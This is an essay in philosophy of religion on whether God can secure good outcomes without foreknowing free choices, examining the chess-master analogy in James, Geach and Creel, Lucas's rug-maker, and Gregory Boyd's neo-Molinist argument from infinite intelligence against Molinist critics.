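# Securing good ends without foreknowing free choices: the chess master argument and contingency planning

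## Foreknowledge, free choice and contingency plans

Philosophers of religion ask whether God can be sure that things will end well if he does not know what people will freely choose. They call God's guidance of the world towards his purposes providence, and the great majority of the Christian tradition has assumed that he knows in advance everything that will happen. A minority of philosophers and theologians hold that not even God can know a free choice before someone makes it, but that he still governs the world, much as a chess expert stays in control of a game against a beginner. William James and Peter Geach both made this comparison. Gregory Boyd, an American theologian in this minority, argues that an infinitely intelligent God loses no security by lacking this foreknowledge, because he has a response ready for every choice that anyone might make.

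Much of the argument turns on words that sound familiar and have narrow meanings in this debate, "free" first among them.

### Free to let it ring

*Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a telephone that will ring at nine tomorrow morning. The person at home, whom we can call Ruth, will either answer it or let it ring. If Ruth has libertarian freedom (which is unrelated to the political doctrine), she could choose either way with everything before the choice exactly the same, including her upbringing, her mood and the state of her brain. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski puts the condition in terms of causes. Given the entire causal history of what Ruth does, and the causal laws of the world, she could still have refrained from doing it.

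Compatibilists hold that Ruth answers freely as long as she does what she wants to do, even if earlier causes settled what she would want. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Theism*, libertarians can also hold people responsible for some actions that their settled characters determine. If Ruth's own earlier free choices made her someone who never ignores a telephone, she may still be responsible for answering, although she can no longer do otherwise.

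Libertarian freedom is hard to reconcile with foreknowledge. Suppose that God, who cannot be mistaken, believed yesterday that Ruth would answer the telephone today. Nobody can now do anything about what God believed yesterday. Since his belief cannot be false, nobody, including Ruth, can do anything about her answering either. So she cannot let the telephone ring, and if answering freely requires being able to let it ring, she does not answer freely.

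Philosophers generally agree that the conclusion follows from the premises, but they disagree about the premises. In the sixth century, Boethius denied that God believed anything "yesterday", because he placed God outside time. In the fourteenth, William of Ockham denied that God's past beliefs about tomorrow are fixed in the way last week's explosion is. Others accept that these beliefs are fixed and give up the claim that a free act needs an alternative. The dispute continues, and the positions differ greatly in how much knowledge they leave God to plan with.

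### Four accounts of what God knows

Theological determinists hold that God determines every event in the history of the world. Calvin and Jonathan Edwards are the usual examples. On this view, God knows that Ruth will answer because he has determined that she will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Determinism* explains that God's knowledge depends on his determining her answer and does not itself cause her to answer. Ruth therefore lacks libertarian freedom, though she may be free in the compatibilist's sense. Concern for God's power and sovereignty typically draws people to the view more than the argument about yesterday's beliefs does.

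*Why Simple Foreknowledge Is Still Useless* (Hasker 2009) defines simple foreknowledge as complete, exact and certain knowledge of the actual future, including free actions. It is called "simple" because its defenders claim only that God knows the future, not that he determines it. For example, God knows from simple foreknowledge alone that Ruth will answer the call at nine, but not what she would have done if it had come at midnight.

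The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina (1535–1600) credited God with that further knowledge, which he called middle knowledge. God knows, before creation, what every possible free person would do in every possible situation. Adams (1991), in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, stresses that Molina took this knowledge to be infallible and combined it with a firmly libertarian view of freedom. It is called "middle" because it comes between two other kinds of knowledge, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* traces to Aquinas. God's natural knowledge is of necessary truths, including that Ruth could answer the telephone and that she could leave it unanswered. His free knowledge is of what is actually so, given what he has decided to create, including that Ruth exists and will answer. Middle knowledge links the two, because it includes the fact that if Ruth were at home and the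 telephone rang at nine, she would freely answer it. "Before" and "between" refer to the order of explanation, not to time.

Open theists hold that the future is partly unsettled and that God knows the unsettled part as possibilities. He knows that Ruth might or might not answer and how strongly she leans each way, and at nine o'clock he learns which she does. *The Openness of God* made the view a large controversy in 1994, but Rhoda, in *Open Theism*, dates it back at least 1,600 years. Its defenders disagree about why God does not know what Ruth will do. Some say there is no truth about it yet, so nothing is missing from his knowledge, while others say there is a truth but God cannot know it. Rhoda adds that God could have known the future completely by creating a world in which causes determine everything, and that he chose not to.

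### What a planner can do with each kind of knowledge

A story from the first book of Samuel helps distinguish these accounts. David is hiding from King Saul in the town of Keilah, and he asks God whether Saul will come for him there and whether the men of the town will hand him over. God answers yes to both. David then leaves, Saul never comes, and the men have no chance to hand him over.

God told David about events that never took place. A God with middle knowledge could do this because he knows what Saul and the townsmen would do if David stayed. A God with only simple foreknowledge could tell David only that he would leave and Saul would stay away, which would not help David decide whether to leave. Hasker has long argued that the difficulty is general. On his view, knowing what will actually happen cannot help God decide what to create or how to arrange events, because the future he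 foresees already includes whatever he decides. David Hunt disagrees and has described cases in which, he argues, simple foreknowledge lets God secure results that he could not secure without it. If Hasker is right, a God with simple foreknowledge has no more control over events than a God who learns what people freely choose only when they choose it.

The open theist's God knows Saul's present intentions and how frightened the townsmen are, so he can tell David what will probably happen. He could not give David an unqualified yes, because the choices are free and still to come. His advice would be better than any human adviser's, but it could still turn out wrong.

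Even with middle knowledge, God's control is limited, because the truths about how people would freely act do not depend on his will. If he knows that Ruth would freely answer the telephone in some situation, he can put her in it. But if she would let it ring in every situation in which he could place her, he cannot bring it about that she freely answers. Critics of Molina raise a separate problem, known as the grounding objection. They doubt that anything could make it true that Ruth would answer a call that nobody ever makes.

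### Fixed plans and contingency plans

A planner without foreknowledge or middle knowledge can still prepare. A fixed plan is a list of steps that the planner takes in order, whatever happens. A contingency plan is a rule that sets in advance how the planner will respond to each thing others may do. Game theorists call such a rule a strategy, and people in some other fields call it a policy.

Suppose a driver has to reach a station across a river. There are two bridges, and a road crew may close either or both overnight. A fixed plan to cross by the north bridge and turn left is useless if the crew has closed that bridge. Under a contingency plan, she would drive to the north bridge and, if it is open, cross and turn left. If it is closed, she would follow the bank to the south bridge and, if that is open, cross and turn right. If both are closed, she would go home and phone the friend waiting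 at the station.

The crew can leave the two bridges in four different states, and the driver has an instruction for each, so she did not need to know beforehand which it would be. She did need a complete list of what might happen, and she needs to see whether each bridge is open when she gets to it. According to open theists, God has the equivalent of both, because he knows all the ways the world might go from any moment on and knows the past and present completely. Ten bridges would require a list of 1,024 possible states, and each further bridge would double its length, which is one reason God's unlimited intelligence matters to the argument.

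Someone who sets out with no plan and rethinks her route at the closed bridge is also flexible, but she is improvising rather than following a contingency plan. Descriptions of the open theist's God do not always make clear which of these he does. In *Does God Know Your Next Move?*, a 2001 exchange of letters with Hall, the open theist John Sanders writes that God's plan is "not a detailed script or blueprint" but a broad intention that God can fulfil in various ways. His example is Moses, who balked at going back to Egypt to speak for God, so God resorted to "plan B" and had Aaron do the public speaking. What Sanders writes is consistent with God having had Aaron in reserve from the beginning or having thought of him on the spot. Rhoda comes closer to describing a contingency plan. On his account, God sets the world's initial conditions, its causal constraints and his own "interaction policies"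 with creatures, and leaves some of the details of history to them.

### Four claims a planner might make

The driver's contingency plan lets her claim only that she has a good response to every state of the bridges. If both bridges are closed, her response is to go home, which is not a very good outcome. A "good" response can therefore mean only the best one that the situation allows.

She could claim a high chance of success. Suppose the crew closes each bridge one night in ten, and the closures are independent. Her fixed plan then gets her to the station nine times out of ten. Her contingency plan fails only when both bridges are closed, which happens one time in a hundred, so it gets her there 99 times out of a hundred. If she makes the trip every day for a year, she should still expect to miss three or four trains. The 99 per cent figure also depends on the assumptions behind it, including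 independence. Unlike the road crew, free people may care where she is going, and somebody who wanted to stop her would close both bridges on the same night.

A guarantee of the final result is a stronger claim than any probability short of certainty. A plan guarantees a result if the result follows whatever the others choose. The driver's plan cannot guarantee that she reaches the station while the crew is able to close both bridges. If there is also a tunnel under the river that nobody can close, and she changes the last line of her plan from going home to taking the tunnel, she reaches the station in all four cases. The additional route makes the guarantee possible, since she is no cleverer and her plan has no more entries than before.

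Even with the tunnel, she cannot guarantee each event on the way, because the crew decides whether she crosses by the north bridge, the south bridge or the tunnel. Theologians mark this difference by calling providence "meticulous" if God ordains every detail of what happens, and "general" if some things happen that he has not ordained. Rhoda (2013), in *Open Theism and Other Models of Divine Providence*, classifies theological determinism and Molinism as meticulous and open theism as general.

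A God who leaves people free and does not know what they will do cannot guarantee every event, because their free choices are among the events. If Ruth really may answer or not, no plan that leaves her free can ensure that she answers. Molina's God is certain that she will because he knows what people would choose and arranges their circumstances accordingly. His plan could fail if people chose differently.

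The real disagreement is over whether the final result is guaranteed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if open theism is true there is no guarantee that everything will work out in the end as God wants. Sanders writes that even so, not just anything may happen, since God acts in history to achieve an unchanging purpose. Both could be right, because a planner may be able to rule out many bad endings without being able to secure the one he wants. A lot depends on what the purpose is. Open theists agree that God can intervene in the world by his own power whenever he pleases, and if his purpose were only that the human race should survive, that power might do for him what the tunnel does for the driver. But they also say that he wants people to enter freely into friendship with him. That result includes free choices, so it is much less obvious what could guarantee it.

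## The chess expert in William James and Peter Geach

William James thought that a final result could be certain even if people made free choices all along the way to it. *The Dilemma of Determinism*, an address to Harvard divinity students that he published in 1884, mostly defends chance. James introduces the chess players only at the end, to answer listeners who feared that he had left God with nothing to govern.

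### Chance on the way home

When James calls an event a matter of chance, he means only that nothing guaranteed it beforehand, so it might have turned out otherwise. His example is his walk home after the lecture, which could take him along Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. He imagines that he takes Divinity Avenue, and that the powers governing the universe then wipe out ten minutes and put him back at the door of the hall, exactly as he was. This time he takes Oxford Street. A determinist has to hold that one of these walks was impossible from all eternity. James doubts that an onlooker could say which, since each fits equally well with everything that came before it.

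This is the same freedom that Ruth has with her telephone, but James deliberately gives it the less flattering name "chance". Some determinists of his day had started calling their own view freedom, and he compares them to people who let a caged bird go with one hand while tying a string to its leg with the other. He thinks anyone who says "chance" openly gives up the claim to control what they call free.

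That could well alarm a believer in providence, because if God does not control people's choices, the fate of the universe seems to depend on whatever they choose. James raises this objection himself and answers it with an analogy to a game of chess.

### The novice and the expert

William James imagines a chess expert playing a novice, intending to win. The expert cannot foresee exactly which move the novice will make, but he knows every possible move and knows in advance how to answer each with a move that "leads in the direction of victory". James writes that the victory "infallibly arrives", however winding the game.

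The expert predicts nothing, so the certainty of his victory comes from his replies. He needs a good enough reply to each possible move, and James simply supposes that he has one. Knowing the possible moves would not be enough, because a beginner with a rule book can list them. Real experts beat novices because novices eventually blunder, which makes the expert's win extremely likely but not infallible, since a lucky novice might find the best move every time. For the victory to be infallible, the expert needs replies that keep him winning even against the best moves, and the game has to end, or he could keep moving toward victory without ever reaching it. Game theorists can prove that a player with such replies wins without predicting anything.

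James then lets the novice stand for free human beings and the expert for the infinite mind behind the universe. He imagines this mind thinking the universe out before creating it, settling on an end but not yet on all the steps. At some points two things will be possible, and whichever happens, the creator knows what he will do at the next fork to keep history from drifting from that end.

The creator's plan therefore includes all the possibilities but leaves many details blank. Nothing settles whether James takes Oxford Street until he acts. Some of the creator's acts also remain undetermined until then, because he has decided to do one thing if James goes that way and another if he does not. He settles the rest of the plan, including the final result, once and for all. In the terms introduced earlier, this is a contingency plan with a guaranteed result. The creator learns many details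 of history only as they occur, but he is certain throughout that his world is safe.

In one footnote, James concedes that his creator exists in time. A mind outside time, like the God of Boethius, would see the options people had together with the ones they took, so nothing would be merely possible for it. James suspects that such a mind is a "gratuitous fiction". In another footnote, he says that God's moves are miracles, though they need not be spectacular. God might work through changes too small and slow for anyone to notice, or he might inspire some people to counteract others. But people whom God inspires, unlike an expert's chess pieces, can presumably refuse if they are free, and God would then need a further reply.

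### What James's creator can promise

The chess passage is a little hard to reconcile with the rest of the lecture. Shortly before it, James describes the world as vulnerable to injury by its own parts. He thinks that when we fail to do our best, the universe may lose a valuable opportunity for ever. If so, the end that the creator guarantees cannot be a world without permanent losses. James also prefers a world with a chance of being altogether good, "even if the chance never come to pass", to a world with no such chance. The guaranteed end must therefore fall short of an altogether good world, and James does not say in the chess passage what it is.

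In chess, an expert who loses his queen and five pawns before giving checkmate has still won outright, so the losses hardly matter. They are harder to dismiss if the pawns represent people.

A critic could also use James's caged bird against him and say that the novice has a string on his leg, since he loses whatever he does. I think the comparison survives this objection, but only because of what the novice keeps.

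At every turn the novice has several moves really open to him, and his choices shape everything about the game except who wins. James argues only that chance and providence are compatible, not that a creator with such a plan exists. To show compatibility he needs just one consistent picture, and his is consistent as long as God can reach the intended end through his own replies to free choices.

### Geach's Grand Master

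Peter Geach, a British philosopher and logician, used the comparison at least twice, and the blog post *God in Check* (2011) quotes both passages. In *Logic Matters* (1972), Geach describes a chess master who plays twenty opponents at once without looking at the boards. The master knows so much more about chess than they do that he can deal with any move without having to improvise or deliberate. Geach sees no evident contradiction in supposing that God's changeless knowledge governs the world in the same way, whatever people choose to do.

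*Providence and Evil* (1977) describes God as "the supreme Grand Master". Some players consciously help his plan and others try to hinder it, but he carries it out either way, varying his play to answer their moves. Nothing they think of can force him to improvise, because he already knows every variation. He can even announce beforehand the square where he will promote a pawn to a queen and give checkmate, and then do it.

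Geach's claim is much bolder than James's. James's expert promises that the game will end in checkmate, while Geach's master also promises the pawn and the square. Every line of play open to his opponent must therefore lead to that square. People can falsify a forecast by reacting to it, so the master's guarantee has to cover anything the opponent does because he heard the announcement, such as trying to block or capture the pawn or moving his king to the far side of the board.

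Geach's master announces that he will win by getting his pawn to a particular square, like a driver who promises both to reach the station and to cross by the north bridge. Keeping such a promise takes more control over events than keeping a promise only to win. Superior knowledge alone does not give him that control. If his opponent can keep the pawn off the square, a master who knows every variation knows that too, and he would be unwise to make the announcement.

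Geach also held that what is going to happen can change, an unusual view that *Geachianism* (Todd, 2011) reconstructs. On this view, if a pilot's quick action saves a plane, it was true before he acted that the plane was going to crash, and afterwards it was no longer true. God can therefore know that something is going to happen, and somebody can still prevent it, without God having made a mistake. Many philosophers have read Geach as an open theist or a forerunner of open theism, although on his view God need never lack a belief about what will happen next.

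Todd applies Geach's view to a story in the book of Isaiah. The prophet tells King Hezekiah that he is going to die of his illness. Hezekiah prays, and God gives him fifteen more years. On this view, the prophet's words were true when he spoke them, and the prayer changed what was going to happen. The Grand Master's announcement cannot work like that, because a player who prevented the checkmate would have thwarted God, which Geach says nobody can do. Todd therefore distinguishes what is going to happen from what must happen, and suggests that a wise God would rest his really important plans only on what must happen. Even with Geach's kind of foreknowledge, God would need replies to whatever people might do to change the future.

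### Creel's decisions in advance

In *Divine Impassibility* (1986), Richard Creel used Geach's chess master to address a different problem, whether God could be impassible, meaning that nothing outside him can affect him, and still love anyone. Many modern theologians doubt this because a loving person responds to others. Creel distinguishes several meanings of impassibility that people confuse. About God's will, he argues that God can respond to people without anything altering his decisions.

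Shields (1992), in *Hartshorne and Creel on Impassibility*, explains how this works. God eternally knows everything that could happen and has already decided what he would do in each case. When one of these possibilities happens, he wills the response he chose for it. Creel suggests calling such decisions "presponses". He does not think God knows free choices in advance, so God's knowledge of the actual world grows as people act, while his decisions stay the same.

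Geach's remark about changeless knowledge can apply to a chess master's repertoire of replies. But a master who plays without looking at the board still has to hear his opponents' moves, so unless he foresees them, his knowledge of where each game stands must change.

Chess has a finite number of positions, but the possibilities open to people form a continuum. For example, there are infinitely many degrees of anger. Creel accepts that not even God could go through such a range one case at a time, but he argues that God does not have to. He pictures two sticks of equal length, hinged at one end, with an elastic band joining the free ends. As the sticks open from shut to straight, they and the band form isosceles triangles of every possible shape. Anyone who sees this has understood all these triangles without considering each one. In the same way, God could attach a response to a whole range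 of situations.

James Keller, one of Creel's critics, asked whether a decision about something that God has not brought fully to mind would be a decision about "one knows not what". Shields considers the suggestion that God uses a formula, as *x* = 3*y* gives a value of *x* for every value of *y*. He replies that some families of equations in whole numbers have no general method of solution, so a formula for every situation in life is a lot to expect. He also doubts that any formula could deal with how an experience feels.

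These objections are serious if God's response has to suit every detail of every situation, as Creel wants. They matter less to a planner who only needs to secure a result. When the driver plans for the north bridge being closed, she can treat all the ways of closing it as one case, whether the crew uses two barriers or three, because the same response works for all of them.

### Five possible strategies

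The objection in *God in Check* would apply even if the possibilities were few. Suppose that God and his opponent have each made five moves, and God has ruled out all but five of the strategies the opponent might be following. He has to choose his sixth move without knowing which of the five he faces. A move that works against one may be a blunder against another, so he could eventually be checkmated. The post recommends that Creel accept middle knowledge, which would tell God what strategy the opponent would use. Otherwise, it argues, Creel's God is the "cosmic gambler" that critics find in open theism.

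A player with a winning strategy does not need this information. In noughts and crosses, a player sometimes has two lines that each need one more square, and the opponent can block only one. The player does not have to guess which, because he can wait and complete the other. A winning strategy at chess would give God the same advantage at every turn. His sixth move would be good against all five strategies, and against an opponent who had no strategy and improvised. Knowing the opponent's intentions might let him win sooner, but it could not make his win more certain.

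But the objection reveals a gap in Creel's argument. Creel claims that God can know everything he needs to decide appropriately in every possible situation without knowing what will actually happen. Suppose one option for the sixth move wins against three of the strategies, another wins against the other two, and none wins against all five. God can have settled on a reply to this and every other position and still be gambling on which strategy he faces.

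Middle knowledge would not always help God either. If the opponent would always find the best reply, and the best replies are enough for a draw, God gains nothing by knowing this in advance. Molina's God is in the same position if Ruth would let the telephone ring in every situation. A reader of the post, signing himself Matthew, argues that an equal opponent can always hold a perfect master to a draw, so the comparison puts God too close to human beings. James and Geach instead make the opponent much weaker than the master. This makes a win likely, but to guarantee one, the master also needs a position from which he can force it.

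### Lucas's rug-maker

In 1976 the British philosopher John Lucas offered a comparison in which nobody has to lose, which Grössl (2025) quotes in *Providence as "Responsible Risk-Taking"*. A father is making a Persian rug with his children, who work at the other end and do not follow his instructions exactly. He is skilful enough to alter the design at his own end so that each of their mistakes becomes part of a new pattern. Lucas concludes that God does not and cannot have "one single plan for the world".

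Lucas's father can promise a good rug, but not a particular one. If a customer orders a rug with a tree in the middle, the father may have to give up the tree after enough of his children's mistakes. The rug he delivers may be just as beautiful, but it is not what the customer ordered. The father can adjust his aim as well as his steps, whereas the chess expert must always aim for checkmate, because nothing else counts as winning. This makes the father's promise easier to keep, but the customer learns less from it about what he will get. The father can be sure of keeping even this promise only if some good pattern can always include the mistakes made so far, and there may be none if the children cut up the rug.

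Lucas is right to deny that God has a single plan if he means a fixed plan, but James's creator has a single plan with many branches. The father in Lucas's analogy might also have a pattern ready for every mistake, although "constantly adapted" sounds more like improvisation.

The rug comparison also differs from the chess comparison in what happens to mistakes. As Grössl describes it, the finished rug looks as if the mistakes had been part of the design from the beginning. James would have disliked that. He mentions a murder at Brockton and denies that it is any less evil for flowing from the nature of the whole. The chess comparison is compatible with his view, because a lost pawn is still a loss when the expert wins.

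Grössl finds all such comparisons insufficient, including those that liken God to a theatre director or the leader of an expedition, because none of them explains how God could secure a particular outcome. His two examples of such outcomes are that humanity does not destroy itself and that some minimum number of people freely enter a loving relationship with God. To guarantee the first, God might have to stop somebody from starting a third world war, which would override that person's freedom. To guarantee the second, he might have to force someone to love him, which Grössl considers logically impossible.

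The second example, friendship with God, is harder for James and Geach. A chess expert can checkmate an opponent who resists to the end, because checkmate does not require the opponent's consent. Friendship does require consent, and a person who keeps refusing has not consented, however well God has responded to each refusal.

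## Gregory Boyd's infinitely intelligent planner

William James and Peter Geach both supposed that the chess master has a good reply to whatever his opponent does. Gregory Boyd, a pastor and theologian, argues that God would always have one because God's intelligence has no limit.

Boyd makes the argument in his 2002 essay *Neo-Molinism and the Infinite Intelligence of God*. He was answering Bruce Ware, who had accused open theists of believing in a "limited, passive, hand-wringing God". Ware asked how believers could know that God will triumph if he can only guess at the future. Boyd thinks this worry comes from picturing God's mind as a larger version of our own.

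### A mind that need not divide its attention

Everyone who believes in libertarian freedom, including Molinists, has to accept that God will not always get his way, so Boyd does not count this against open theism in particular. He asks whether God loses any more control by knowing some of the future only as possibilities. By control he means God's ability to fit people's free decisions into his plan, with an ideal response prepared for each.

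1. A finite mind has only so much attention. The more possibilities it has to prepare for, the less well it prepares for each.
2. An infinite mind does not use up its intelligence. God can attend to each of any number of possibilities as though it were the only one.
3. God is therefore as ready for each thing that might happen as he would be if he were certain that it would happen.
4. So he loses no control by not knowing beforehand what people will freely choose.

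Suppose a student has a week to revise, and the examiner may set any one of twenty questions. If she knew the question in advance, she could spend the whole week on it and write a better essay. A student with unlimited time and a perfect memory would write the same essay whether or not she knew the question. Boyd holds that God is like the second student. He says that anyone who thinks God would be better prepared for a certainty than for a possibility must be assuming that God's intelligence is limited.

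Boyd compares God to a chess master in *Satan and the Problem of Evil* (2001). Like James's expert, Boyd's master predicts nothing but has a reply to every possible move. She may have to risk some pieces against a formidable opponent, but she is "certain of victory". Boyd thinks a player who had to know or control her opponent's moves would be insecure. He adds that no human could anticipate every possible game, whereas God has known from eternity everything that could happen.

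### What Ruth might do

Boyd calls his view neo-Molinism because he accepts that God has middle knowledge but thinks Molina left part of it out. According to Molina, God knows what Ruth would do if the telephone rang at nine. Philosophers call a statement about what she would do a counterfactual, since the telephone may never ring. Boyd adds might-counterfactuals, such as "If the telephone rang at nine, Ruth might answer it and might not," which an omniscient God also knows if they are true.

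A Molinist will say that there is no gap for such truths to fill, because either Ruth would answer or she would not. Boyd replies that these two statements are contraries, so they cannot both be true but can both be false. "Everyone at the table is French" and "Nobody at the table is French" are contraries, and both are false if one diner out of four is French. The contradictory of "Everyone is French" is "Someone is not French", since exactly one of those must be true. Boyd says that, in the same way, the contradictory of "Ruth would answer" is "Ruth might not answer".

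Boyd keeps the rule that every statement is either true or false, though critics have often accused him of giving it up. Hess (2011) makes this correction in *Four Views on Divine Providence*, a review of a book to which Boyd contributed. If Ruth might answer and might not, Boyd counts both "She will answer" and "She will not answer" as false.

The usual test for such statements supports Boyd on the logic. William Lane Craig, a philosopher and a leading defender of Molinism, explains the test in Reasonable Faith's *Would've, Could've, Might've*. To judge whether I would buy a new car if I were rich, we consider the possible worlds most like ours in which I am rich. It is true that I would buy the car if I buy it in all of those worlds, and that I might if I buy it in at least some of them. On this test, "might not" is true exactly when "would" is false. But "would" also implies "might", so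 the statements Boyd needs must include both "might" and "might not". He puts them that way in a later article, where he sorts claims about the future into what will certainly happen, what will certainly not happen, and what might and might not happen.

Boyd thinks God's middle knowledge includes some truths about what people would do, as well as truths about what they might do, because some actions follow from a settled character. He holds a person responsible for such actions if she formed that character by her own free choices, but not if God gave it to her. So God may know that if Ruth freely lived in a certain way for twenty years, she would become someone who always answered, though she might or might not live that way.

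Boyd claims several advantages for this over Molina's view. He does not need truths about Ruth's free choices that have held from eternity with nothing to make them true, which the grounding objection attacks. Ruth settles the matter herself when the telephone rings, so he thinks her freedom is easier to defend. Climenhaga and Rubio, in *Molinism*, also argue that people would not be free if God knew and used the truths that Molinists say he does. Boyd's God creates people who might end up in hell, without knowing when he creates them that they will. And Boyd can take at face value the biblical passages in which God says "perhaps", changes his mind or tests people to find out what they will do. He had discussed such passages at more length in *God of the Possible* (2000).

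By 2008 Boyd disliked the term "counterfactual", which he had used himself, because it suggested to him that there is a settled future for such statements to run counter to. He said he would rather speak of "would-factuals" and "might-possibilities".

### The rigged roulette wheel

In 2006 Boyd, Alan Rhoda and Thomas Belt argued that the same contradiction holds in the future tense, between "will" and "might not". Craig and Hunt (2013), in *Perils of the Open Road*, reply that whether the two contradict each other depends on what "might not" means. They take Boyd, Rhoda and Belt to mean only that present causes leave the event open. In that sense, Ruth might not answer the telephone even if she will. She is able to let it ring, and nothing forces her to pick it up, but she will. Craig and Hunt conclude that the future can be both settled and open.

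Boyd and his colleagues had tried to rule this out by proposing that a plain prediction that something "will" happen is strictly true only if causes already guarantee that it must. They reasoned that a speaker who meant less would add "probably". Craig and Hunt answer with a gambler who has rigged a roulette wheel and announces that the ball will land on 20. A spilled martini disables the device, but the ball lands on 20 anyway, by luck. The gambler's prediction was true, although nothing guaranteed it. They also point out that God is free to annihilate the world tonight. Unless he has promised not to, nothing guarantees that the sun will rise tomorrow, so the proposal would make it untrue to say that it will.

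The roulette case is convincing about how people use "will", and "would" is ambiguous in the same way. If "Ruth might not answer" means that she has the power not to, Molina can agree and still hold that she would answer. If it means that "Ruth would answer" is false, the two statements contradict each other, so one of them must be false. But the contradiction doesn't establish which one, and Molina will deny that Ruth might not answer in this sense.

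To decide between them, Boyd has to rely on his other argument, that before Ruth exists, nothing could make it true that she would answer. Craig and Hunt do not accept that anything has to make it true. They agree that a true statement must correspond to how things are, but they regard the claim that every truth needs something in the world to make it true as a further, controversial doctrine. They are defending truths about the actual future, however, and Hunt rejects Molinism. Someone could accept their view of those truths and still doubt that there are truths about how Ruth would have responded to a call she never received.

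Elijah Hess, the reviewer mentioned above, later argued that anyone who accepts the usual test for "would" and "might" has good reason to become a neo-Molinist. Kirk MacGregor conceded that the argument was valid but rejected the test. Hess (2019) defends the test in *The Neo-Molinist Square Stands Firm*.

Boyd's argument about infinite intelligence does not depend on who is right about this. An open theist who thinks there is a truth about what Ruth will do, but that God cannot know it, could still say God is perfectly ready for either choice.

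### Equal readiness, unequal results

A doctor may be equally ready for a patient with a broken wrist and a patient with an incurable tumour, knowing exactly what is best to do for each, but only the first will recover. Boyd's argument gives God the best response to every choice, but some of these responses may still fail to achieve God's goal, just as the driver fails to reach his destination when both bridges are closed and the best he can do is go home.

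Readiness therefore falls short of control unless knowledge of people's choices could help God only by improving his responses to them. Boyd needs this assumption to get from his third step to his fourth, and it is doubtful. If the doctor knew that her patient would fall if he climbed a certain ladder, she could persuade him to stay on the ground, which would be better than the best treatment of his wrist. God could likewise use middle knowledge to decide which situations people face.

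Boyd raises this objection against himself. He admits that his God gives people options but cannot ensure that they will choose the one that best suits God's purposes. But he argues that Molina's God is hardly better off.

### Choosing one history or a set of histories

Before creating anything, Molina's God considers every history he could bring about, with all the free choices in it, and selects one. Boyd's God selects a set of possible histories, and people's choices decide which of them comes about.

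Suppose God wants someone to carry a warning to a village, and he can ask Anna or Ben. Each is equally likely to agree or refuse, regardless of the other's answer. Molina's God knows what each would say, so he fails only if both would refuse, which is one chance in four. Without that knowledge, Boyd's God asks Anna, and half the time she refuses.

If Anna refuses and the warning can wait, Boyd's God then asks Ben. Like Molina's God, he now fails only if both refuse, so preparing for Anna's refusal has worked as well as middle knowledge would have. But if there is time to ask only one of them, he has a one in two chance of getting the warning delivered, while Molina's God has a three in four chance, and more intelligence would not narrow that gap.

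Boyd's main reply concerns what Molinists call feasible worlds, the histories that God can bring about given what people would freely do. A history in which Anna freely agrees to go is possible, but God cannot bring it about if she would refuse, just as he cannot have Ruth freely answer a call that she would ignore. Adams notes that Alvin Plantinga used this point in his free will defence, which argues that God and evil are compatible. Plantinga argued that the best patterns of free action might be ones that God is unable to obtain. Boyd adds that God cannot select choices one at a time. The history in which someone chooses splendidly on one occasion may also be the one in which he chooses badly on another, and God cannot have the first choice without the second. Boyd says that both Gods are "stuck with" collections of choices that fall short of what they wanted.

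That is true, but it does not mean they are equally constrained. The contents of each bundle are also easier to separate than Boyd suggests. If Ben would be brave in a storm and cruel at a feast, Molina's God can send him into the storm and keep him away from the feast, unless something else God wants depends on Ben being there.

More generally, Molina's God could always follow the same contingency plan as Boyd's God and do just as well. Since he also knows how every other plan would turn out, he can choose a better one whenever there is one. So he never does worse than Boyd's God, and sometimes he does better.

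Boyd answers that nobody can tell which unrealised histories were feasible, and he argues that the Molinist faces the same difficulty. If better feasible worlds are so easy to find, he asks, why did God not choose one without the people he knew would damn themselves? The Molinist has to say that leaving them out would have meant losing something else of value. Boyd says the same of a fully predictable world, and he can specify what God would have had to give up to get it, namely libertarian freedom.

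A Molinist will protest that people can be free in a world where God knows what they would do. Boyd recognises this, and his final position is that no such world is feasible. If he is right, God loses no control by lacking middle knowledge of free choices, because he could not have had it. This reply is better than the others, but it depends on the grounding objection, or on some other reason to think such knowledge is impossible, rather than on God's infinite intelligence.

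### Eighteen helpers instead of six

Boyd's one concession to the Molinist about planning is that God may have to spread his resources thin over many possibilities, though not his intelligence. Boyd is "inclined to agree" that Molina's God would have an advantage here, if middle knowledge were possible.

For example, a refugee is about to leave a city by one of three roads. Six people must already be waiting along the road she takes to hide her, and nobody can get from one road to another in time. A planner who knows which road she will choose needs six helpers, while one who doesn't know needs eighteen, six on each road, and twelve of them will not be used. If the planner who doesn't know has only twelve helpers, he can cover two roads fully and leave the third empty, or put four on each and have too few on every road. He may be infinitely good at deciding which of these is wiser, but that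 doesn't give him the six extra helpers he needs to cover every road.

Longer plans make the difference larger. If each of the three roads divides into three, and each of those into three again, there are 27 routes, and placing six helpers at the end of every route takes 162. An infinite mind can hold a list of 27 routes, or 27 billion, without effort, but a planner who knew the route would still need only six helpers.

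This is hard to reconcile with Boyd's claim that God's response to a possible event is "not one iota less perfect" than his response to a certain one. If the refugee needs six helpers on her road and finds only four, God's response to her choice is less than perfect, however well he thought about it beforehand, because being ready requires having the means to respond as well as knowing how to respond.

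An omnipotent planner can avoid much of this inefficiency. He could create eighteen helpers as easily as six, or wait until the refugee has chosen and then put six on her road. The concession matters to him only when he needs something that he cannot produce on demand, or has decided not to. For instance, the refugee might trust only an old friend, and even an omnipotent being cannot create a twenty-year friendship in one evening. The helpers may also be free to refuse. If God prefers to work through ordinary people and natural causes, he has limited himself to what they can supply. Boyd seems to have something like this in mind when he writes that God might use "the world's resources" less effectively.

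Sometimes the preparations also conflict. Suppose she will need her brother to have stayed in the city all his life if she takes the north road, but to have moved to the coast years ago if she takes the south road. He cannot have done both, so no amount of resources would let the planner prepare fully for either choice. The planner would have to know which road she will take, or take a chance on it.

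Even after the concession, Boyd maintains that his God has far more control than a God with simple foreknowledge, who sees what will happen without having chosen it.

### Whether a plan would bind God

Craig raised a different objection in a 2010 podcast, shortly before he and Boyd published opposing essays in the book that Hess reviewed. Craig argued that if Boyd's God has a response ready for every choice, God knows what he himself would do in every situation, which gives him middle knowledge of his own actions and so destroys his freedom.

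The objection depends on the order of explanation. On the Molinist account, God first knows what creatures would freely do, and his will has no part in making it so. He then decides which world to create and, in the same act, how he would respond in any circumstances. If there were truths about his own responses before that decision, he would find them already in place, as he does the truths about Ruth, and would learn what he was going to do without having chosen it.

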